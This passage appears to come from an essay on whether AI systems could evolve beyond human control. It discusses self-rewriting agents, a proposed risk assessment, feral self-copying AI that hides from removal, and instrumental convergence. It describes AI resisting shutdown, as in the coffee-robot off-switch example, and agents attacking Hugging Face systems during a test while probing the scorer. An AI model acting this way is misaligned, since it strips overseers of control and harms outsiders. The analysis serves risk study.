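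In the first three rows, variation and heredity are plentiful, and people largely control what lasts. The first two rows describe breeding, though often the kind Darwin called unconscious selection. The third is less clear, because an agent can edit its own memory or write instructions for other agents, but it is still breeding as long as people decide which agents to keep running.

*Continual Harness* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites it as a reason for urgency. The rewriting produces variation, and if someone copies the agent, the copies inherit the changes. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) considers Lamarckian evolution in AI alongside the Darwinian and "agent-directed"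 kinds.

People could also lose control of variation but keep control of selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models systems that design their own successors. In the model, people can't control which successors a system proposes, but they decide which ones get computing time, so they control fitness, the rate at which each program leaves descendants. The paper acknowledges that this control depends on people keeping hold of the computers. It also requires people to be able to tell which successors are safe, which is again the problem with testing.

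The fourth row is the only one where survival itself decides what gets copied. Müller and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. An ecosystem would need this ability. For evolution to follow, the copies would also have to vary in ways they pass on, and keep finding computers for many generations after people start removing the copies.

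Rana and Singh argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until somebody can measure it. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

1. Can it replicate or start new instances of itself?
2. Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions?
3. Can it vary, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself?
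4. Does something select among the variants, such as sales, user engagement or success at evading removal?
5. Does it have access to the outside world, for example through a browser, cloud computers or robots?

They would also require developers to record what each prompt, memory and merged model was derived from, and to base release decisions on fixed limits. For instance, an agent could not rent cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision.

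The proposal usefully shifts attention from how capable a model is to whether it could start a lineage. But an agent that people retrain and sell could have most of the five properties and still be fully domesticated, so counting properties is not enough. Regulators would need to know whether people can still stop the copying, and Rana and Singh's proposed shutdown tests come closest to measuring this.

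### What would happen if AI went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that uncontrolled self-copying would be dangerous, because AI systems competing for survival over many generations could become dominant and resist being switched off. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he thinks someone will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose.

Domesticating an AI would offer only limited protection if it escaped. Domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, but *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the biology, notes that many have gone feral anyway. An escaped AI might likewise keep some trained habits at first, but selection would no longer maintain them.

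Attempts to remove feral AI could also make it harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a million copies of a program are running and 1 in 1,000 can hide from detection software. A clean-up that removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones leaves 9,990 ordinary copies and 500 hidden ones. The hidden share rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, and an identical second clean-up raises it to about 71 per cent. Only about 350 copies then remain, so the clean-ups have worked unless the survivors can multiply again.

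Boudry expects a long arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that defenders would have domesticated AI to help them. This argument is reasonable for programs that depend on people for computers and electricity. It would be less reassuring about systems that could do without us, because they would be more like competitors than parasites. Boudry mentions the large animals that our ancestors hunted to extinction, but he doubts the case applies, because feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI.

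### Self-preservation without evolution

Many people who worry about AI argue, without relying on evolution, that a capable system would protect itself because doing so helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. The argument goes back to Steve Omohundro (2008), who wrote that AIs will have a strong drive towards self-preservation unless someone explicitly builds them otherwise. He makes a similar argument about self-improvement, and expects that if the gain is large enough, a system will break the protections that prevent it or trick a human operator into helping.

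Suppose the coffee robot succeeds on 90 per cent of its trips when nobody interferes, but somebody switches it off during half of them, so its success rate falls to 45 per cent. If it can safely disable the switch, the rate returns to 90 per cent. A robot that plans only to fetch coffee will therefore disable the switch if it understands what the switch does and can reach it. It would do this even if it had no fear of death and had not evolved to avoid being switched off. If its goal also penalised disobedience heavily enough, it would leave the switch alone.

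An evolved drive to survive and an instrumental one would lead to different behaviour. The coffee robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and would destroy itself if that were the surest way to deliver it. A robot with an evolved drive might refuse. A test in which the agent dies only after completing its task, like the one suggested for Masumori and Ikegami's treasure hunt, could help distinguish the two drives. Hendrycks also separates them. He expects "fitness convergence", in which systems come to share whatever traits help them spread. He notes that these traits needn't include self-preservation, since an agent can sometimes spread its information best by sacrificing itself for its copies.

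Boudry finds instrumental convergence much less convincing than evolution. He argues that animals have lasting drives they can't put aside, whereas a program's "goal" is narrow, temporary and tied to its assigned task. A language model that receives no questions will wait forever. The engineer Eric Drexler raises a related objection in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), a passage of which Boudry quotes. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Many AI products also combine dozens of models that run briefly for one purpose, so there may be no lasting agent to preserve.

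These objections are strong against the idea that intelligence brings a general desire for power, but weaker against the coffee robot argument, because the robot has the kind of narrow goal that Boudry describes. It resists being switched off only during the task, but an agent could do harm in that time, especially if the task is long. Drexler's point is a stronger objection to the argument, because a loose collection of models may not plan as one agent. Still, separate models working on the same task can pursue it together.

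Some critics also compare AI development to natural selection in a different sense. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers act like natural selection because they keep whatever produces the behaviour they want, without knowing how it works inside. This comparison concerns the training of a single model, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights and models don't compete for survival. The model may learn something its developers didn't intend, as Sims's creatures did when he scored them for speed.

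In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Agents can therefore attack outsiders without permission even if nobody has selected them for survival.
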